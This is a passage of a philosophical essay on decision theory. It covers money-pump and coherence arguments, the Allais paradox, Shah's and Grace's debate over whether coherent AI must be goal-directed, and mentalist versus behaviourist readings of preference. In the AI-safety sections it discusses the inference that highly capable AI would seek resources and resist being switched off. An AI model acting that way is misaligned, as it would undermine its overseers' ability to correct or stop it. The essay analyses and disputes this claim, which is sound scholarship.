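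The agent could refuse either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes a rule that would make it refuse the second: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it accepted B, and A is worse than A+, so it refuses to trade B for A and keeps the album.

Thornley argues that following this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. At least one of them must be no worse than X, since otherwise it would have taken X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X,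 which contradicts the fact that at least one of the two is no worse than X.

The rule matters because simpler ones fail. For instance, an agent might trade only for things it strictly prefers. If it starts with A and is offered first B and then A+ in exchange for B, it will refuse B because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A. It will then end up with A, although it could have had A+ by accepting both trades.

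Thornley directs this argument at a claim he finds throughout the AI safety literature, that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He checked the theorems people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's and Bolker's don't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

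In the discussion of Thornley's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions and that a theorem about money pumps is easy to prove. If an agent will pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, and it can't be money-pumped, then it won't move from 3 back to 1 unless someone pays it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated.

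Gustafsson's answer to rules like Thornley's goes deeper. He assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options that are still open. Once the agent has swapped A+ for the album, A+ is gone, and refusing the bare egg because of it looks like honouring a sunk cost. With this assumption he builds a pump that agents with gaps can't escape. The agent owns the egg, and accepting any of these offers ends the trading:

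1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Gustafsson argues that it should therefore accept the third offer, because refusing might leave it with the album less $1 and couldn't lead to anything it likes better than the album. At the second offer, it is then choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and it might choose either. So at the first offer, refusing might leave it with the egg less $2 and couldn't lead to anything it likes better than the egg less $1. It therefore pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for nothing.

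An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this pump too. Having refused to pay $1 for the egg, it won't pay $2, and having refused the album, it won't take the album and pay a dollar. It leaves with the egg or the album and all its money. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent may take its past choices into account. A machine, at least, could presumably work like this, since it would need only a memory and one extra check. So Gustafsson's principle might be right about rationality but still predict agents' behaviour poorly.

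Another objection to Thornley is that an agent that has gaps in its preferences but remembers its choices behaves like one with complete preferences, because after choosing B over A+ it treats B as at least as good as A+. This seems right within a single series of offers, but it is wrong across separate occasions if the agent starts each one afresh. The agent may pick B over A+ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday. A utility function that fits both choices needs u(B) ≥ u(A+) and u(A) ≥ u(B). That implies u(A) ≥ u(A+), but the agent always picks A+ over A.

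### The Allais choices

The usual case against the independence axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn. The prizes, in millions of pounds, are as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small risk | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Eleven tickets | 1 | 1 | 0 |
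| Ten tickets | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose the sure million over the small risk, and the ten tickets over the eleven. Each choice seems sensible by itself. A guaranteed million doesn't seem worth gambling with, and when you'll probably get nothing anyway, a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one million.

No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice requires u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5). The second requires 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1). The table shows why the choices conflict with independence. In each choice, both options give the same prize for tickets 12 to 100. Without that column, the two choices are identical, and under the axiom a column that is the same for both options can't affect which is better.

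Here too, a money pump can leave someone with these preferences worse off whichever number wins. Suppose she holds the eleven tickets and pays £100 to swap them for the ten. The organiser then announces whether the winning number is between 1 and 11. If it isn't, she gets nothing and has lost £100. If it is, she has ten chances in eleven of winning five million, and the organiser offers her a sure million instead for another £100. If she accepts, as her taste for certainty suggests she will, she ends up with £200 less than the eleven tickets would have paid her.

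If she sees this coming, she can keep the eleven tickets, or take the ten and resolve to refuse the later offer. In her defence, she might say that by the time of the second offer she has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing, and that this risk still matters to her. Gustafsson would disagree, for the same reason that he rejects Thornley's rule.

Another way to defend her is to describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If a million is worth 1, five million 1.2, plain nothing 0, and nothing with regret −2, then the small risk is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, less than the sure million. The ten tickets are worth 0.12 and the eleven 0.11, so both her choices now maximise expected utility. This may be a fair description of some people, but redescribing outcomes in this way could make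 almost any choice count as maximising expected utility.

### Which mental state would satisfy the axioms?

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood asks what sort of mental state a preference would have to be for the axioms to hold. The theorems about risk require a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, and Wedgwood doubts that rationality can require people, whose minds are finite, to have infinitely many preferences. Gustafsson holds that a person has a preference if comparing the two options would produce a ranking, much as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. Wedgwood thinks that mere dispositions are not subject to such strict standards. Someone can be disposed to hold two incompatible beliefs without being irrational, as long as they never hold both at once.

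Even a finite set of preferences may not meet the other axioms. Wedgwood considers three things that "preferring" could mean:

- Liking one option more. People have mixed feelings, and they can like a witty but callous acquaintance's company in one way and dislike it in another. There is nothing irrational about this, yet it doesn't yield a single ranking.
- Choosing one option over another. Suppose someone can't rank a career in the army against one in the church and regards either as eligible. Now add an army post that pays $500 more. The original army post drops out, while the church remains eligible. So the church beats the original post when the better-paid one is available and doesn't beat it otherwise, and no fixed pair of utilities can represent this.
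- Judging one option better. Suppose you think A is probably a little better than B, but that if it isn't, B is enormously better. You would sensibly choose B, so your choices don't follow this judgment.

The third reading can be repaired by supposing that people choose whatever has the highest expected goodness according to their beliefs. Their rankings would then satisfy the axioms. But Wedgwood points out that beliefs about goodness would then explain the choices, so utility as a measure of preference would be superfluous.

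His doubts are about people and the everyday meaning of "prefer". They apply much less to something like Yudkowsky's penicillin system, which satisfies the axioms because somebody built it to.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales examines whether the money pumps support the prediction that artificial general intelligence will satisfy the axioms. He uses the term for AI that is at least roughly as capable as humans at cognitive work. The argument is that developers will put great effort into making such systems competent, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent.

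It already fails for continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without limit. This looks odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. (Bales suspects, against Thornley, that the pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model behaviour. He doesn't argue the point at length.)

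Bales also doubts that competent systems will avoid exploitation altogether. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards still vote by majority, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Presumably nobody exploits this often enough to make boards change their procedures. Bales admits that the comparison is only suggestive, but the same point applies to machines. A weakness does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to use it, and is able to. Someone can also cheat a machine with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it.

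Consistency also has drawbacks. Making a system consistent takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at its job, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. Consistency may even be worse by the system's own preferences. Suppose a system has the preference cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and designs a successor that prefers A to C and has no cycle. The successor would give up resources to get A instead of C, even though its designer prefers C to A. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in the situations they meet most often, without making them do so fully.

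### Every policy maximises some utility function

Suppose an agent does satisfy the axioms. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that this tells us nothing about how it will behave, because we can find a utility function for any policy whatever. Let h be a history, which is everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. For any policy, define

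U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent gets 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it does anything else. Following the policy at every step therefore maximises total utility.

Suppose that each second a creature can twitch, crawl towards some food, or lie still, and that it always twitches. Shah's function assigns a utility of 10 to ten seconds of twitching, but only 6 to crawling for four seconds to reach the food and then twitching for six. The creature therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, even as it starves near the food. Nobody can pump money out of it either, because it twitches no matter what it is offered.

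Bales treats the fruit trader the same way. Perhaps it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Having a fruit at one time is a different outcome from having it at another, so these preferences don't form a cycle, and the agent got exactly what it wanted for the three pence it paid.

The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences relate to each other, but not what they are about, so they don't exclude such functions. If an outcome is a whole history, no outcome comes up twice, so an observer never sees the agent rank the same pair differently. The observer can't detect a violation of independence or continuity either, because those axioms concern lotteries and the observer sees only what the agent actually did.

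Many writers on dangerous AI have inferred that a very intelligent machine would maximise expected utility, and would therefore gather resources and resist being switched off. But the twitching creature also maximises expected utility, and it has no use for resources. Shah notes that Steve Omohundro, whose paper on "basic AI drives" is a standard source for the inference, assumed at the outset that his systems had goals. Shah also thinks that intelligence doesn't guarantee goals, since a twitching machine could contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose an action. He agrees that nobody would want to build such a machine, and that people may well build machines with goals, but neither point follows from the axioms. He also expects that a machine that explicitly represents its utility function would usually pursue goals, since a function has to be fairly simple for a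 machine to store it.

### Does coherence still push agents towards goals?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could maximise some utility function. But she argues that we should ask which behaviours become more likely when agents are under pressure to be coherent, not which are logically possible. Such pressure can change the probabilities even if it rules nothing out.

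Grace's second objection is that a creature can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Suppose the twitching creature, whom she calls Alex, has actual preferences and beliefs that conflict. Shah's function fits Alex's behaviour but doesn't describe what Alex wants. If Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, the twitching will probably stop. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect only the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument.

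Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the program in fact prefers that its user have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could claim that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

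Grace guesses that such changes usually make what the agent already wanted more consistent. An agent that will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is likely to settle on about twelve, and unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue. It will also waste less, and so be more effective at changing the world in one direction.

This is a plausible account of agents that have conflicting preferences and the means to revise them, but Grace qualifies it. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she observes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. It also isn't obvious to her that an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, and Bales's example of the successor system gives a reason for doubt. If a creature has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, the argument may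 not apply to it. So her reply works best for agents that we already have reason to think have something like goals, and it doesn't refute Shah's conclusion that the axioms alone don't provide that reason.

### Limiting what utility may depend on

We can make the hypothesis of a utility function informative by restricting the outcomes. Suppose the creature's utility may depend only on whether it has food. It twitches instead of reaching for food beside it, so having food can't be better than having none. If we then connect a lever so that twitching delivers food and lying still doesn't, and the creature knows this but twitches anyway, having food can't be worse either. The only utility function that fits gives both states the same value. If we also require that the creature prefer one of them, no function fits, and we can conclude that it is neither seeking food nor avoiding it.

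Shah says that utility functions defined only over the state of the world at a single moment can't capture everything of interest. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, as the victim of a money pump would, but they wanted the trip.

So we need some principle for deciding which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes are distinct only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He allows a preference for staying at home over going mountaineering to depend on whether staying would be cowardly, but not merely on whether mountaineering was available. This rules out easy excuses for inconsistent choices, but it requires a prior view of what a rational agent may care about. Describing options by the situation in which they appear also brings back the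 problem of Savage's impossible acts. As Wedgwood points out, "the army when the church is the only alternative" can't occur in a lottery where other things are on offer. Descriptions this detailed can make the agent's choices consistent, but they can also prevent us from applying the theorem that was supposed to produce the utility function.

A second proposal is to favour simple utility functions. Bales suggests that advanced AI systems may have relatively simple ones, because these are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend towards simplicity. A penalty for complexity counts heavily against a creature whose movements follow no pattern, since its function would have to list the right movement for every history. If the creature makes one of two movements each second, there are over a million possible sequences in twenty seconds. But the penalty does little against a creature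 that always twitches, because "1 for every twitch" is about as simple as a function can be. Comparing the function with the policy helps here, because a chess player's function, "win", is far shorter than a list of the right move in every position, whereas the twitching creature's function merely restates its policy.

We also have to limit the beliefs we attribute to the creature, since it might want food and be convinced that twitching will get it. Bales therefore suggests assuming that the agent's probabilities roughly match the evidence.

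With such limits in place, we can use a utility function to make predictions that might turn out to be false. Bales considers an agent that gets 1 unit of utility for every chess game it wins, at any time and in any place. Since there is always another game to win, we can expect it to value its own survival and to want more resources, which we couldn't infer from the axioms alone. Similarly, suppose the fruit trader cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with. If it pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana and another to swap the banana for a carrot, it won't pay a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If it may also care about when each trade happens, we can't infer from the first two trades whether it will make the third.

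## Does a utility function cause choices or only describe them?

A utility function that fits an agent's preferences may correspond to something inside the agent that produces its choices, or it may only summarise those choices. Philosophers have tended towards the first view, called mentalism, and economists towards the second, called behaviourism. The disagreement matters for whether goals influence actions, because a summary of an agent's actions can't cause them.

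### Utility as a summary of choices

When Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, he wanted to rid economics of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". As Guala recounts in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Samuelson started from choices alone. He required only that someone who selects one batch of goods over another doesn't also select the second over the first. This was enough for most of what economists wanted to say about consumer demand, and the economist Hendrik Houthakker found a stronger condition in 1950 that yielded the rest. Economists call this approach revealed preference theory. (Historians disagree about whether Samuelson himself was a behaviourist.)

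On the behavioural reading, saying that a woman prefers coffee to tea means that she chooses coffee, or would choose it, when she can have either. An observer may then give coffee a utility of 2 and tea a utility of 1. Coffee gets the higher number because she would choose it. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends this reading in *Rational Decisions*, regards it as a fallacy to say that she chooses coffee because its utility is higher.

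A utility function that only records choices can still be useful. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes the economist Ian Little, who compared such a function to a map of England. Little thought the map explained the terrain, even though surveyors make it from the terrain alone. A map does help a walker predict what is over the next hill, and the function can similarly help predict further choices. But it can't cause those choices, just as redrawing a map doesn't change the terrain.

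On the behavioural reading, an agent with a different utility function would choose differently by definition, so this doesn't satisfy the test for causal influence. If we swap the woman's two numbers, we are now describing a woman who chooses tea. Similarly, a man stops being a bachelor when he marries, but his being a bachelor and his being unmarried are one fact, so neither causes the other.

So on this reading, the woman's utility function has no causal influence on what she drinks, but the same is true of everyone else, and we learn nothing from this about what goes on inside any of them. Behaviourists can accept that something in her head makes her reach for the coffee. They don't call it "preference" or "utility" when they do economics. We can still ask whether a goal she has in mind affects her choice, but her behavioural utility function doesn't refer to that goal.

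Some philosophers have tried to find causes within the pattern of choices. Suppose the woman would also choose a coin toss that might win her a coffee over one that might win her a tea. If her preference for coffee is just her choosing it, perhaps that choice causes her choice of coin toss. To test this, we would have to change the first choice and nothing else, for example by nudging her hand towards the tea. She would presumably still choose the coin toss for coffee, because whatever produced both choices would be the same as before. To change both choices together, we would have to change their common source, and a behavioural preference isn't that source.

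Thoma explains that the behavioural reading remains attractive because it leaves out what happens inside the agent, and so can cover choices made in different ways, as long as they are consistent. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons.

### Choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs

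Samuelson's method assumed that consumers know what they are choosing. When they don't, people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too.

A behaviourist could say that Tony prefers Vesuvio because he would go there if he believed both were open. Guala finds this sensible but self-defeating, since beliefs are the sort of psychological state behaviourists set out to eliminate. Defining beliefs by behaviour as well doesn't help, because we can infer Tony's beliefs from his behaviour only if we already know his preferences. The umbrella case had the same problem, because an observer couldn't tell whether the walker expected rain or cared more about what happened when it rained.

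Thoma concedes that economists must describe an agent's options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. She regards the concession as small, because preference is still choice, though between options as the agent understands them. This seems adequate as a defence of the definition, but it means that economists cannot do entirely without psychology.

Many economists hold only that choices are evidence of preferences. This claim is much easier to defend, but it is compatible with mentalism, because a choice can be evidence of the preference that caused it.

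### Preferences as causes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning that to prefer A to B is to judge A better than B after considering everything relevant. He thinks preferences combine with beliefs to cause choices. For example, Tony's preference for the restaurant Vesuvio and his belief that it is closed together lead him to choose Bella Napoli.

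Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences with electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, only traces such as the trail it leaves in a cloud chamber, but physicists believe in electrons because their best theories refer to them. Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat mental states the same way:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions refer to mental states such as preferences and beliefs.
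2. In a normal science, we should accept that the things our best theories refer to are real, unless we have special reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So, unless we have such reasons, we should accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

They think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices are the only evidence economists ever have about preferences, it doesn't follow that preferences are choices.

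A behaviourist might reply that the theories refer only to mathematical functions, which needn't stand for anything in the mind. Dietrich and List answer with functionalism, the view that a state counts as a certain kind of mental state if it plays the right role for the agent. A state that represents the world for the agent is a belief, and one that directs its actions is a preference.

This answer is a better argument that preferences are real than that utilities are. The two machines described earlier chose identically between lotteries, one by calculating with stored utilities and the other by looking up lotteries in a long list. The list directs the second machine's choices, so a functionalist can say that the machine has preferences, but it doesn't follow that the utility 0.7 is inside it.

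Dietrich and List also argue that we would still need preferences even if we had a full account of the brain. If we know that a cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen, we can predict that it will go to the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Making the same predictions from the cat's nerve impulses would take an unmanageable amount of information.

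For a mentalist, then, whether a particular goal influences what an agent does is a factual question, and the answer may differ between agents. But functionalism limits the possible answers, as did the account of desire as a disposition to act. Under functionalism, every preference must have some influence, so a goal without any would have to be something other than a preference, such as an aim the agent merely professes or a table of numbers its program never reads.

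### Dispositions and what lies behind them

Guala rejects both readings and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs. Salt is soluble because it has some property that makes it dissolve in water, and we can know that it is soluble without knowing any chemistry. Likewise, someone who prefers Vesuvio has some property that makes him go there when he believes it is open. Guala calls this property the causal basis of the preference, and it can vary from case to case.

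Suppose Tony once felt ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he had a gut feeling against it. The second time, his stomach didn't react, but he remembered the illness and decided not to eat the pizza. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. Guala says we can correctly attribute the same preference to Tony on all three occasions.

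However, Tony's goal of staying well may not have influenced all three equally. If he had stopped minding illness just before the second occasion, he would have found no reason to refuse when he deliberated, and might well have eaten the pizza. If he had stopped minding just before the third, he would probably still have refused it out of habit. So on Guala's account, an agent can keep a preference after the goal that gave rise to it has stopped influencing what the agent does.

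The causal basis doesn't have to be psychological. Guala describes a car buyer who compares cars two at a time and picks whichever is better on at least two of three counts:

| Count | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

The buyer prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A committee that votes by majority can have the same cycle, as the company board did. Guala sums up his view as "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". We might remove the buyer's cycle by getting her to weigh all three counts together, but we would have to change the committee's voting rules to remove its cycle.

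In all of these cases, the agent's behaviour responds to incentives. Researchers found that hermit crabs given electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and Guala counts this as a genuine preference. A drug habit that no change in price could affect would fall outside the theory of choice, although he notes that addicts' habits are rarely that rigid.

Guala maintains that preferences, as dispositions, are causally effective. He also accepts that naming a disposition doesn't tell us how it produces its effect, as in Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". To find out whether Tony's concern for his health influenced his choice of dinner, we have to look at the causal basis of that disposition.

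### Explaining a cup of tea

Mentalists often claim that only their reading lets decision theory explain choices in the ordinary way, by citing desires and beliefs. Thoma argues that even those who want such explanations should read the preferences in decision theory behaviourally.

Thoma uses her own breakfast as an example. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second morning. Thoma calls attitudes like these coarse-grained, because they are about simple things like tasting coffee.

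Suppose someone chooses coffee one day and tea the next, and has a meeting on only one of those days. A decision theorist can't describe her options just as "coffee" and "tea", because her preference would then reverse from one day to the next. She isn't indifferent between them either, since she would have made the same choices even if her flatmate had misplaced the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. The outcomes therefore have to include whether she has a meeting, and probably also how good the coffee is, how much is left and whether she is in a hurry.

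Suppose the taste of coffee adds 1 to her utility and being jittery at a meeting subtracts 2. Coffee then has a utility of 1 on a free day and −1 on the day of a meeting, while tea has 0 on both. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to outcomes described in such detail. She acts on her liking for the taste and her wish to stay calm, and the utility of "coffee on the day of a meeting" only records how these balance out. A behavioural utility function can still help her flatmate discover these desires by drawing his attention to features that affect her choices, such as the meeting.

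A mentalist could answer that her preference is the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on some days and tea on others, whether or not she is aware of it. On this view, someone who attributes a utility function to her claims more than someone who lists her choices. If her flatmate has seen her only on free days, when she chooses coffee, then a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything he has seen. But that function is wrong about the mechanism, which would make her choose tea before a meeting.

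Both sides can accept that her desires affect her choices. If she stopped caring about staying calm, she would drink coffee before meetings too. So even if Thoma is right that a utility function is only a summary, the agent's goals may still influence what she does.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing how people decide, but argues that we need the behavioural one to say how they ought to decide. If he is right, we can advise someone to have consistent preferences without claiming anything about what causes her choices. A claim that her goal has no influence on her choices is descriptive, and it requires the mentalist reading.

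### A man who minimises his own happiness

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which describe his attitudes. They argue that the two can differ, though economists usually assume they are identical. As an example, they imagine a man who knows clearly what he desires. We can measure how happy each option would make him, but he behaves as if he were trying to minimise this measure.

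Suppose his options are three holidays. The seaside would give him 8 units of happiness, a city 5, and staying at home 2. He chooses as follows:

| Available | His choice |
|---|---|
| Seaside, city | City |
| Seaside, home | Home |
| City, home | Home |
| All three | Home |

These choices are consistent. The function u = −h, where h is his happiness, represents them, with −2 for home, −5 for the city and −8 for the seaside. The fitted utility function therefore ranks the options in the reverse order of his desires. Rubinstein and Salant say it would be absurd to treat his behavioural preferences as a sign of his well-being.

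They suggest that the man might have a mistake in his "operating system", a mental problem, or a rule of thumb that has nothing to do with what he wants. Whether his desires influence his choices depends greatly on which of these is true.

Suppose the mistake works like a misplaced minus sign, so that he ranks the holidays correctly by how happy they would make him but then picks the lowest-ranked one. If his tastes change so that staying at home would give him 9 units instead of 2, the city becomes the least enjoyable option, and when all three are available he goes there instead of staying at home. His desires strongly influence what he does, even though he never gets what he most desires.

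A second version of the man always picks the cheapest holiday, and the holidays he would enjoy more happen to cost more. If his tastes change in the same way, he still stays at home, because his desires have no influence on this choice. Before the change, the two versions chose identically from every menu, and u = −h fitted both. So an agent's acting against its goal doesn't show that the goal has no influence.

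Behaviourists would say that he prefers to stay at home. His case is harder for functionalists. If his preferences are whatever directs his actions, then the man who picks the cheapest holiday seems to prefer cheap holidays, and something other than directing his actions must make his longing for the seaside a desire, such as how he feels when he thinks about it.

Some preferences never show up in a person's choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each choose a or b. Both players most prefer that both choose a, then that both choose b, and least prefer a mismatch. A player can reveal that he prefers to match the other's choice. But he can't reveal his preference for "both a" over "both b", however strong it is, because he never gets to choose between them when he doesn't control what the other player does.

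### Different minds behind the same preferences

The man's choices fit the descriptions "maximises −h" and "minimises h" equally well. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can't determine from representation theorems alone which of several such descriptions is true of an agent's mind. Representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic wouldn't make it a human teller.

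They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, so it assigns him the same ones as before, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

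One might object that nobody could be in such a state because desires and preferences can't differ so completely, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that this would be an additional psychological assumption, which the theorem doesn't provide. If Holmes's state is possible, his new goal of harming Adler doesn't influence his choice of plan, and even complete information about his preferences wouldn't reveal that goal.

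The philosopher Lyle Zynda has discussed a related problem, that the same preferences fit different pairs of beliefs and decision rules. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that makes it easy to construct such a pair. Replace every probability p below 1 with

b = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

A probability of 0.3 becomes about −0.57, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers can't be probabilities, since some are negative and some are greater than 1, but they are in the same order as the probabilities they replace.

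Another agent in the penicillin case could have degrees of belief of 8 and −0.57 instead of the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. It would follow a different rule, converting each degree of belief b into 1 − 1/(b + 2) and weighting the utilities by the result. The rule turns 8 into 0.9 and −0.57 into 0.3, so this agent also gives the sister penicillin. It would make the same choice as the original agent in every other case too.

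The same trick works with utilities. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, the fitted utilities were 1, 0.7 and 0. A machine that stored 1, 0.49 and 0 and averaged the square roots of these numbers would have the same preferences. The stored numbers would influence its choices, but an engineer would have to know the square-root rule to adjust the numbers correctly. To make the machine treat B as if its utility were 0.5, the engineer would have to store 0.25.

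Zynda responds that only the features shared by all the representations are real. On this view, a person can think rain is more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. The two agents with the penicillin would then have the same beliefs, described in different notation.

Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference between degrees of belief matters. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien would take a little more thought, presumably in part because those two degrees of belief are much closer together. Zynda's view is even harder to accept for a machine whose memory we can inspect, since an engineer could see whether it stores 0.9 or 8.

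We could try to avoid the problem by assuming that the fitted numbers match the ones in the agent's head, but Meacham and Weisberg think this assumption is either unjustified or uninteresting. As a claim about people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Prospect theory, in which people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, predicts people's preferences more accurately than expected utility theory, although expected utility theory still has defenders. One could insist that these shoppers get extra satisfaction from a bargain on groceries, but if we count every habit and impulse as part of utility, utility is just whatever remains of preference once we set belief aside.

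Alternatively, we could define an agent's utilities as the fitted numbers. This would guarantee the match, but the advice to maximise expected utility would be empty, because anyone who had utilities in this sense would already be following it. If we used the behavioural reading to tell people how they ought to decide, our advice would have to be that their preferences should satisfy the axioms, and the utility function would add nothing to it.

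### Evidence other than choices

When several descriptions fit the same choices, one may be true even if we don't yet know which, or there may be no fact about which is true. Dietrich and List argue that there often is such a fact. They borrow a case from Amartya Sen about a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home. As a guest, he takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, and the small apple when only the medium and the small are left. He could be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on preferences about which apple he takes from which selection.

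All of these explanations fit his choices. Dietrich and List would ask him about his reasons, or check which explanation best fits what we know about related behaviour. For example, a guest who wanted approval might take the large apple when nobody was looking, while one who had made politeness a strict rule might not.

Sometimes it is enough to record more about the choices themselves. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a person who goes through a list and takes the first satisfactory option. If we record only which options were on the list, over many occasions he looks indifferent between all the satisfactory ones. If we also record their order, we can see that he always takes the first satisfactory one.

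For the man who minimises his happiness, watching more closely might not help, as long as his tastes and the prices stay the same. But if staying at home became more expensive than the other holidays, the version of him that looks for the cheapest holiday would go elsewhere. The version with the misplaced minus sign would still stay at home, unless the expense changed how happy he would be there.

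## How can one test whether a goal influences what an agent does?

The direct test is to replace the goal and see whether the agent acts differently. This is rarely possible with people, and with a program it requires knowing where the goal is stored. Researchers have therefore proposed indirect tests. In some, the experimenter changes the consequences of the agent's actions, and in others, an observer checks how well a supposed goal predicts what the agent does.

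These tests can examine whether a goal influences an action, or whether the action influences the outcome the agent wants. Both links exist when the man in the earlier example injects his sister with penicillin, because his wish that she live influences his action and his action influences whether she lives. Either link can also exist without the other. A football fan watching at home wears a lucky scarf because he wants his team to win. He would wear a different scarf if he supported the other team, so his goal influences his action, but the scarf has no effect on the match. For the man who always picks the cheapest holiday, the choice affects how happy he will be, but his desire for happiness doesn't influence the choice.

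### Diagrams of decisions

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem, with arrows for causal links. Square nodes are decisions, round nodes are chance variables (which the agent doesn't choose), and diamonds are utilities, which measure what the agent is supposed to pursue. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

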